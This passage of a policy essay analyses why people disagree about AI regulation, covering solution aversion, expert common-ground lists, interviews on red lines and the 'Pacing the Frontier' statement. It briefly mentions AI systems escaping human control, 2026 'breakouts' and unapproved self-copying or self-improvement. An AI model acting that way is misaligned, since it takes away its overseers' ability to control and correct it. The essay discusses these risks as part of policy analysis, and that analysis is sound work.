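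Later work on climate communication gives some reason to expect smaller effects. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, tried to replicate three highly cited messaging strategies and found limited evidence that they persuaded anyone. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 people. Six changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and the effects varied little between the parties. The researchers included Campbell and Kay. The megastudy measured environmental attitudes and behaviour more broadly than the 2014 experiment, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, a 33-point effect confined to one party would be an outlier among the megastudy's results.

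Nobody appears to have run the same kind of experiment on AI. The closest evidence is a correlation in *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a statistical analysis of a public survey. Among respondents who thought current regulation wasn't strict enough, 59.8% were likely to express strong concern about AI becoming uncontrollable, compared with 28.7% of those who thought it appropriate. Solution aversion would produce this kind of correlation, but so would ordinary reasoning, since people who fear uncontrollable AI have good reason to want stricter rules. To separate the two explanations, researchers could show everyone the same evidence about AI, along with a randomly assigned proposal for either a federal licensing agency or a market-based remedy, and then ask how likely they think a catastrophe is.

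Trump's remarks fit solution aversion, but they also fit other explanations. On 13 September he told reporters that the warnings were exaggerated, and in the same exchange said the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way. *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (Edelson, 2026) reports that he posted "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" the next day. Someone who sincerely thought extinction very unlikely and valued the lead over China could have said the same things without any bias.

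His administration's conduct is slightly stronger evidence. In June it had forced two of Anthropic's models off the market because it feared their hacking skills. Officials took a danger from AI seriously when they had chosen the remedy, but the president dismissed the warnings when other people proposed a slowdown. Solution aversion predicts that pattern. But the dangers were also different, because testers can try out a model's hacking skills today but can't test whether AI would cause human extinction.

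Other Republicans kept the two questions separate. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took AI's risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax" but still wanted the industry to take the lead on regulation. Politicians who reason this way can keep opposing a moratorium, but unlike those who have dismissed the danger, they have a reason to look for a remedy that gives up less of the American lead.

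The bias could also push estimates upwards. A person who has long wanted to curb the big technology companies may find it easy to believe in an AI catastrophe. An opponent's motives are poor evidence about the risk in either direction. Sacks brought up motives when he told the companies to stop pretending to be purely altruistic, but a company that fears lawsuits may still be right about its models.

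### Two camps that disagree about everything

Politicians and journalists often sort people who comment on AI into two camps and assume that anyone who disagrees with a camp on one point disagrees with it on all of them. In a post on 14 September, Trump described a "sick conspiracy against AI and Data Centers" and said only China was happy about it. He was grouping together people with very different complaints. Someone can object to a data centre over its electricity use and still think talk of extinction is nonsense. Amodei, whom Trump attacked by name that day, wants tougher export controls to keep the United States ahead of China.

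An older version of the two-camp picture concerns the experts. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe the stereotypes in *Views on AI aren't binary* in order to challenge them. In the caricature, "Ethics" researchers care about harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and the mistreatment of workers, while "Alignment" researchers care about extinction. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause made the quarrel public. Researchers working on AI's social harms might have welcomed a slowdown in the industry, but some criticised the letter for paying too much attention to speculative risks.

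The stereotype is partly accurate. Bristow and colleagues thought the conflict stemmed partly from a real disagreement about the probability of AI escaping control, which Alignment researchers took seriously and Ethics researchers considered negligible for the foreseeable future. The two groups also tended to have different values. Alignment researchers mostly wanted to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while Ethics researchers gave priority to people who are already disadvantaged.

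But both groups blamed competitive pressure and weak accountability for many of the problems, and both supported many of the same policy proposals. Researchers within each group disagreed about other questions, including whether openly released models would pose a significant risk and whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic. A legislator therefore can't infer a researcher's position on either question from their view of extinction risk.

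By the autumn of 2026, treating the two disputes as one had become even harder to defend. Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, both spoke at a Washington conference called the Pro-Human AI Assembly. The heads of the AI companies publicly agreed about the danger but not about the bills. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups were sceptical and feared that the talks would let the industry police itself.

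Bristow and colleagues argue that sorting people into camps leaves fewer "surprising validators", people whose support for an idea carries weight because nobody expected it. A conservative may listen more carefully to Bannon than to Sanders about AI risk. Legislators would find more of these people if they asked each expert about a particular measure instead of the cause as a whole.

### From knowledge of the risk to the design of policy

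A scientist who understands how dangerous AI is may know little about how to write a law. Hubinger's work gives his opinion weight when he says that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, but it gives him no special knowledge of whether Beijing would honour a treaty, how quickly the Commerce Department could hire inspectors, or how much economic growth the public would give up for safety.

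Officials sometimes ask the AI industry to help work out how it should be regulated. Tillis wanted the industry to start "a kind of Manhattan Project", work out how to regulate itself, and then work out what it needed to punish companies that broke the rules. "We could codify some of them," he said of the results. Johnson wanted the companies to sit down with Congress and "figure out what the right balance is", according to Murphy (2026), in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*.

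It makes sense to ask engineers which tests work and which safeguards are feasible. But balancing a company's freedom against other people's safety isn't an engineering problem, and the companies have a stake in it. If Tillis had separated the questions, he could have asked the industry for the facts and left the standards and penalties to Congress. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted something closer to this, with strong federal standards and independent testing.

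In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described four roles for scientific advisers. A "pure scientist" publishes findings and takes no interest in the decision. A "science arbiter" answers factual questions that officials ask. An "issue advocate" tries to narrow the choice to a favoured policy, while an "honest broker of policy alternatives" widens the choice, or at least makes the options clear. Pielke accepted open advocacy but objected to "stealth issue advocacy", in which scientists present their favoured policy as if the science required it.

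Pielke used two imaginary meetings to explain when facts are enough to settle a decision. If people in a room learn that a tornado may be coming, they all want to survive, so knowing its path is more or less enough for them to decide what to do. If the same people are debating abortion, scientific information won't settle the matter, because their values differ. AI catastrophe resembles the tornado in that almost everyone wants humanity to survive, but Pielke's tornado case also requires reliable information about the threat and a shelter that everyone trusts. Forecasts of AI risk differ widely, and some people think the proposed safeguards would make things worse.

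In Pielke's terms, Amodei's two essays on pacing are issue advocacy, because he openly argues for one plan. An honest broker would have given Congress several options, perhaps including no new law, with the likely effects of each. The AI Futures Project came closer to that role in the summer, when it compared four ways of pacing American laboratories, although its staff also had preferences.

Pielke's scheme fits AI poorly in one respect. The climate scientists who advised governments generally didn't run power stations, but many of the people who know most about frontier AI work for the companies that a law would regulate. They also hold shares in those companies and have seen unreleased models that no independent adviser can examine. A panel of honest brokers would depend on the companies for much of its evidence, at least until outsiders have permanent access.

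Technical and political questions also overlap more than the faulty inference suggests. Whether a pause would work depends partly on whether inspectors could detect secret training runs, which in turn depends partly on chip design. A computer scientist may have authority on that technical question, but not on whether a government would let the inspectors in.

### Plain disagreement about a remedy

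People can reject a slowdown without confusing the two disputes. One test is whether they would still object if they thought the risk was twice as large. Bessent would, because his objection depends on what he expects China to do.

Johnson's position also looks more coherent when each remedy is considered separately. On the day he ruled out a moratorium, he said that "you need independent auditors" and transparency from developers, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). He rejected a transnational agency to regulate AI, but expected Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to "make commitments to one another". He thought the fear of extinction was overblown, but still favoured auditors, one of the measures Amodei had asked for three days earlier. His claim about the risk may have been unrelated to his claim about China.

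His argument is weaker when he applies it beyond a moratorium. Two days earlier, he had said that the United States would lose the race if Congress rushed into an emergency session "to try to regulate AI". A halt in training could plausibly make the country lose its lead, but it's much harder to see how a duty to report incidents would, so an official who raises China against every measure is no longer comparing remedies.

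Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat and former technology executive, disputes the trade-off. He argued that the country can strengthen AI safety without losing the race, as reported in PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026). Warner and Johnson disagree about how much safety rules would set the country back in the race, and they could still disagree about this even if they gave the same odds of extinction.

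Some of the pessimism in Washington was about Congress more than AI. In ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), Republican Senator Rick Scott asked, "Did we balance a budget?" and then wondered why anyone thought that Congress would "get AI done". Trump made a separate objection, that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. That may be wrong, but it is an argument against needing a new law, and he could have made it without calling the danger a hoax.

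### Accepting the risk and carrying on

Governments can also accept that the danger is serious and still build AI. In November 2026 Qiushi, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

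Chinese policy, however, combined more regulation with more development. In August 2025 China's State Council issued its "AI Plus" plan, which aims to have AI devices and agents in very wide use by 2030. On 3 November 2026 the economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. A day later a Chinese company published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the most capable open-weight model in the world.

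This needn't be a contradiction. Chinese leaders may expect safety standards to keep the danger manageable, or they may fear an American lead as much as Bessent fears a Chinese one. The essay may also reflect the views of the party's theorists more than those of the officials who decide how fast to build, since an article in a party journal isn't a government decision.

The essay weakens one argument that China would never pause, namely that its leaders don't see the danger. But it gives no sign that China would stop alone, and neither the essay nor China's conduct that month shows what Beijing would do if Washington offered to stop too. China's continued building also doesn't show that its leaders privately consider the risk small, just as Bessent's refusal to pause doesn't show that he does.

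## Measures supported by experts who disagree about the risk

In November 2025, two groups with very different expectations of AI published a list of measures they all supported. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had written "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted in "AI as Normal Technology" that AI would change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

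The list came out of a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) hosted in July 2025. Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini spent two days there looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint essay, which the others revised until it represented their views. Asterisk published it as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

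### What the two groups agreed on

The essay supports these measures:

- Developers of frontier AI should have to disclose their safety measures, and should publish detailed reports on why they believe their systems are safe.
- Independent auditors should evaluate AI systems regularly during training and again at the end.
- Whistleblowers should have stronger protection, and independent safety researchers should have safe harbours, meaning legal protection for good-faith testing.
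- Governments should build the expertise to track AI, evaluate models that matter for national security, and coordinate defences that AI companies can't put in place themselves.
- Nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making.
- Governments should watch for rapid AI self-improvement in secret, and companies should quickly make public what they know about capability trends and safety incidents.

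The two groups often had different reasons for supporting the same measures. Both wanted alignment research and ways to control AI systems even if alignment failed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such controls to provide much of the protection. "AI 2027" predicts that they will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so it treats solving alignment as essential.

The experts also disagree about whether recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor think that obstacles outside the laboratory, such as a lack of real-world data, would prevent it from doing so. But they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, so they have their own reason to want to know early if this happens.

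Neither group gave a probability of catastrophe in the essay, so it documents agreement between people who expect different things of AI but doesn't show how much their risk estimates differ. The list also leaves out licensing, a pause and restrictions on open-weight models, which are the three most contested remedies.

### Forecasts that events have overtaken

The authors also agreed that "strong AGI", which could do virtually everything people do just as well but faster and cheaper, would probably not arrive before 2029. They expected that AI systems in early 2029 would still be unable to "independently discover new science". Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote "AI 2027", only barely agreed with this. Their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035, respectively.

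Results in mathematics overtook the forecast about discovery in less than a year. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in *Import AI 467* that OpenAI used an internal model in the summer of 2026 to solve ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. He points out that people chose the problems, so whether the model made these discoveries "independently" is still open to some argument. But anyone who had planned on AI making no discoveries until 2029 would have been badly unprepared.

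Most of the policy agreement didn't depend on that forecast. The authors wanted legislation that people could support "regardless of the particular AI timeline". An audit is useful whether AI starts making discoveries in 2026 or 2036, and faster progress mainly makes it more urgent.

Two points of agreement are less secure. Both groups thought it generally good for AI to spread through the economy, but the "AI 2027" authors regard AI as a normal technology only until strong AGI gets close. If strong AGI is closer than they thought, they have less reason to welcome rapid adoption. The rule about critical systems applies only to current AI. The "AI 2027" authors think it may make sense to hand important decisions to AI once someone has rigorously shown that it is aligned or under control. If a company claimed to have shown this, the claim could divide the two groups.

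Their later positions are compatible with the list, but Lifland's December 2026 call for a pause as soon as possible goes far beyond it. Narayanan and Kapoor were planning an early warning system, which fits the shared aim of tracking what AI can do.

### Twenty-five interviews about red lines and transparency

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that automates AI research. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but 16 also expressed some doubt, on technical grounds, that it would lead to explosive growth.

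They were divided over red lines, which are limits that, once crossed, should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. The interviewers' example, taken from a statement drawn up at a meeting of scientists in Beijing, would forbid any AI system from copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

One difficulty is specifying the limit. Suppose a treaty forbids models that score above 90% on a test of AI research. Inspectors could check the score, but a model might pass the test without being able to design a successor, or fail it while speeding up research in ways the test doesn't measure. A ban on "autonomous self-improvement" is closer to the danger but much harder to apply, since ordinary programming tools already improve software automatically. One interviewee said that red lines become more "decoupled" from the risk as they become more concrete.

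They also worried about verification. A researcher at a frontier company said it would be "a nightmare" to get people to prove they were following the rules. Some thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or an unjustifiable amount of surveillance.

The third objection was about timing, because a red line blocks useful work if it comes too early and is useless if it comes too late. The evaluation group METR measures AI progress by how long the tasks that AI can complete take a human. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports that some analysts find this length has doubled about every four months since 2024. At that rate, a government that set its limit at tasks eight times longer than it should have would act a year late. The measure is also becoming less reliable, because it is hard to create enough tasks that take people several days.

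Red lines are still harder for companies to get around than more flexible rules. A former researcher at a frontier company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A company may persuade an official with broad discretion that a particular model is an exception, which is harder to do when the limit is fixed.

A red line can also make a disputed measure conditional, like the pause in *Coordinated Pausing*, and sceptics can accept a conditional measure more easily. But both sides still have to agree on the trigger, and their different forecasts affect which trigger they would choose. One interviewee thought the automation of AI research might turn out to be "not that big of a deal". Someone who considers that automation the last safe moment to stop would want it to trigger a halt.

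### How many of the interviewees preferred transparency

Five of the 25 interviewees clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often without being asked about it directly. The paper's abstract claims more broadly that almost all of them favoured measures based on transparency. Field went further in his later article, writing that they "universally agreed" on two priorities: giving the government and the public more visibility into AI development, and improving the government's capacity to forecast AI and build safeguards.

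These claims can all be true, because someone can want both transparency and red lines. But the paper gives detailed support only for the five. Its interview questions covered red lines and mitigations in general, but none was specifically about transparency. The interviews are therefore good evidence that some people who dislike red lines want transparency instead, but weaker evidence that nearly every researcher wants it.

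These researchers proposed that companies report how far they have automated AI research, give outsiders more insight into the models they use only internally, and keep meaningful human oversight. The second proposal matters because outsiders may not be able to learn about the most important models by using them. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view, half thought companies would keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only four expected a public release.

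About one in seven of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited took part, and the sample was not random. Field alone identified the themes in the transcripts, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have found the same ones. The interviews took place before the breakouts of 2026, which may have changed some people's views on red lines.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

The employees' July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that people would need to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Neither the joint essay nor the interviewees had settled on developing the means to slow AI down. The statement does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories warned that capabilities could outrun people's ability to understand or control AI systems, and wrote that competition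 makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone.

The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, Hubinger, and Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic six weeks later. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories. "They don't want a pause," he told Nolan. He said they wanted the option to pause.

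Some signatories did want more than an option. A copy of the signatures and comments that akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, made on 28 July shows how far apart their personal views were:

| Signatory | Comment |
|---|---|
| Micah Carroll, OpenAI | The world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban |
| David Clyde, OpenAI | Afraid of every path he sees without a negotiated slowdown in the near future |
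| Jeremy Hadfield, Anthropic | The current pace isn't dangerous yet but could become so within a couple of years |
| Nate Kratzer, Meta | Good outcomes are most likely, but the risk of catastrophe is high enough to take seriously |
| Danny Sawyer, Google | Pacing could do more harm than good, but a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one |
| Dylan Moore, OpenAI | The United States should keep its edge and not slow down while competitors advance |

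Moore's view of rivals is close to Bessent's, while Carroll can imagine wanting something like the ban that Sanders proposed. Moore and Carroll could sign the same text because it calls only for preparation. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also reported that the signatories disagreed with each other. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, for example, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

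Kokotajlo publishes rough probabilities for how the world will handle advanced AI, and he became noticeably more optimistic, largely in response to the statement. People usually cite risk estimates as reasons for choosing a policy, but in this case support for a policy changed his estimate.

### An older list and where the lists overlap

In 2024 the quarrel was mostly the older one between people who feared extinction and people who cared more about harms AI was already causing. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, argued that both groups should support six policies, "each for their own reasons":

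- more AI expertise in government, helped by better pay and faster hiring
- investment in the science of measuring what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are
- independent auditing, perhaps beginning with some of the AI systems that federal agencies buy
- a public system for tracking AI incidents, with government money and powers of investigation
- disclosure of information such as training data and internal test results
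- clear rules on who is liable when AI causes harm.

Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner, who both worked at CSET, based their proposed list on research and conversations with advocates. Nobody from the two groups signed it. Bristow and colleagues similarly found that year that the two groups already supported many of the same policies.

The table compares the four sources. A dash means that the measure does not appear in the source, though its authors or participants may well support it.

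| Measure | Arnold and Toner | Asterisk essay | Field and colleagues | *Pacing the Frontier* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government expertise | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Disclosure or reporting by developers | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Independent audits | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Information about incidents | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Whistleblower protection | – | Yes | – | – |
| Liability | Yes | – | – | – |
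| Tools for slowing development | – | – | – | Yes |

Most of the measures that experts support despite disagreeing about the risk are ways to find out what AI systems can do and what companies are doing with them. Almost none would directly stop or slow anyone.

### Why people who disagree can support the same measure

The simplest reason experts who disagree about the risk support the same measure is that it costs little. In the threshold formula, even a sceptic's estimate can justify a low-cost measure, as it did with the reporting duty. Field similarly argued for preparing for recursive self-improvement because, if AI progress slows down, the preparation "will have cost us very little".

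Many of the measures also help against several dangers. An auditor's finding that a model can break into company networks matters both to people who worry about criminals and to people who worry about AI escaping its developer's control. The audit would be worth paying for even if both groups were wrong about extinction.

New information can also lead people to agree on a policy even if their risk estimates don't converge. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and another at 1%, and both would support a pause only above 6.7%, the threshold for the long pause in the earlier example. An audit then finds evidence that both consider ten times as likely if the world is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the first person's estimate should rise to about 71% and the second's to about 9%. The gap between their estimates grows from 19 percentage points to 62,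 but both people now support the pause.

That makes the case for audits stronger than the 2023 forecasting exercise might suggest, because a government can choose a policy without reconciling the two estimates. But it does need evidence strong enough to raise the sceptics' estimate above the threshold, and it needs both sides to interpret that evidence in roughly the same way, which they may not do.

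Preparation also keeps options open. Suppose that developing tools for a slowdown costs 0.01% of L, the loss from a catastrophe, and that having them ready would be worth 5% of L if the world came to need one. Someone who sees only a 2% chance of needing a slowdown would expect to gain 0.1% of L, ten times the cost. This person can support building the tools while firmly opposing their use now. Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, similarly wrote when she signed that deliberate pacing is a potentially extreme measure that may never be necessary, but that nobody can safely invent it in the middle of a crisis.

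Having an option can also be dangerous. If the same person saw a 10% chance that a government would abuse the tools to seize control of AI, at a loss of 2% of L, the expected harm would be 0.2% of L, or twice the benefit. They should then oppose even the preparation. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines raised this worry when he signed, writing that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI into a few hands. But he concluded that people should start early on mechanisms that avoid the problem.

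### Incompletely theorized agreements

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this kind of cooperation an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same measure for different reasons. For example, two judges can reach the same verdict without sharing a theory of justice.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) apply the idea to AI policy, where some scholars focus on near-term harms and others on long-term ones. They argue that such an agreement makes sense when the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an achievement that such agreements made possible.

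Limits on military AI are one example, since activists with near-term and long-term concerns have already worked together on them. Another is the fight against AI-generated disinformation. Disinformation harms public debate now, and a society that can't agree on basic facts would also be worse at handling more powerful AI later.

Stix and Maas also argued that experts have more influence when they are united. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems largely agreed on concrete policy goals, and they helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited such systems. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and missed a chance to get politicians interested in responsible development. These cases are suggestive, but a few examples can't show how much of the difference was due to unity, and the missile treaty also needed the support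 of two governments.

Stix and Maas acknowledge that the idea has weaknesses. People who haven't discussed their reasons may not know where their agreement ends, and it can break down suddenly when circumstances change. A hasty agreement may also cut off a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. The worst outcome, in their view, is an agreement on principles too vague to act on, which hides the dispute and achieves nothing. They recommend agreeing on something like a certification scheme with named safety tests, rather than statements such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development".

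### What shared wording can hide

By that standard, the joint essay does fairly well, because it specifies who should carry out audits and when. "Pacing the Frontier" does less well. It doesn't specify which tools the government should develop, who would control them or what would justify using them. Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta, signed the statement but wrote that people would need much more clarity about what it means to be able to pace the frontier.

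The open letter's vagueness was partly deliberate. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, explained that the letter attracted signatures because it separates preparing for a slowdown from starting one, uses "pacing" where earlier campaigns had said "pause", and doesn't spell out the threat to human survival. People who disagree about any of these things can still sign it.

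Vague wording also lets supporters read their own policies into a statement. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, backed the statement in August while calling for "clear, mandatory rules of the road for AI" (Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*). The statement doesn't ask for mandatory rules, and some signatories might oppose them. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, for example, hoped that the tools would not be "expansive or excessive".

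Even the more concrete measures leave enforcement open. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both proposed independent evaluators but disagreed about whether anyone should have the power to block a model. A legislator who hears that everyone supports audits therefore still doesn't know whether they agree on what should happen when a model fails one.

Transparency is similarly ambiguous. The joint essay calls for important safety information to reach the public quickly. A company could call itself transparent after sending a confidential report to one government office, which would help officials but not outside researchers. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI wanted oversight to cover both private and public models while protecting sensitive data, which a law would have to define.

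### Who took part

The people who reached these agreements were unusually willing to agree. Carlini based his draft partly on conversations at The Curve, a conference that brings together people with different views of AI. Second Thoughts' *A Coalition For The Future* describes how often attendees found common ground. People who accept an invitation to such an event probably like looking for common ground. No one who wrote the joint essay holds a view as extreme as Yampolskiy's near-certainty of doom or LeCun's complete lack of concern about extinction.

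The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" were a small minority at their companies. On 28 July, they made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, according to an outside count that Mowshowitz reproduced, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn. The others may have disagreed, not wanted to take a public position, or never read the text. Senior people were much better represented, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. The signatures are good evidence that many influential insiders want the option to slow down, but they don't show what most employees think.

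Some critics also suspected the companies' motives. OpenAI helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Rules that big companies help to write may favour those companies. Robert O'Callahan, an engineer at Google, answered such critics in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). He believed that everyone he knew who had signed was sincere, and suspected that people look for ulterior motives partly because the alternative is disturbing. His defence of his colleagues is fair, but sincere employees can still support a text that benefits their employer, so the details of any eventual rules need checking.

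### Whether the measures are too weak

The shared measures may look inadequate to people who think the danger is large and near. In comments quoted by Mowshowitz, Nate Soares of MIRI critiqued the July statement clause by clause. He said that if engineers disagreed about a bridge the way experts disagree about AI, the authorities would close it at once. He doubted that "security measures" could contain a superintelligent system, and asked how more oversight would solve the problem. He wanted the text to say that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control.

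The strength of this objection depends heavily on how soon a catastrophe might happen. If a government needs two years to set up audits and an incident database, those measures won't help with a catastrophe that happens after one. Someone who expects a catastrophe that soon could agree with every item in the joint essay and still think it doesn't address the main problem.

Mowshowitz agreed with much of the criticism but replied that the measures are necessary even if they aren't sufficient. A government can't enforce a slowdown without people who understand AI, reliable information from the companies and a way to check that everyone is complying. He also thought that many people wouldn't have signed the statement if it had included the word "stop". MIRI's own plan supports his claim that the measures are necessary, since it starts with building an "off switch". Soares himself called the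 statement progress.

The reply works best for measures that a stronger policy would need anyway. Field recommends that the government fund research into verifying AI treaties, because no country can credibly propose limits that nobody can check. He also wants the US government to run its own version of METR's test, and Congress to question AI executives under oath about recursive self-improvement. The hearings could begin almost immediately, but the verification research might take years, so worried people have a reason to want it started first.

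A mild measure could still do harm if it replaced a stronger one. There is little sign that this happened among the people who signed the July statement. Amodei called for a slowdown less than two months later, and White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that major developers backed him. Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, who signed the statement, later endorsed the bill to ban superintelligence. According to the New York State Assembly (2026), state legislators asked the laboratories on 3 September to agree on a pace immediately and let third parties verify it. The legislators added that this should not replace action by governments.

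Governments are more likely than the signatories to stop at the mild measures. The White House accord of 29 September included audits, which nearly everyone supports, but no request for any company to slow down. An official who wants to do no more can now point to the audits. Supporters of a slowdown would have a better answer if they had also agreed, before the audits began, which findings should lead to one. Such an agreement would be a red line, the kind of measure that divided the 25 researchers.
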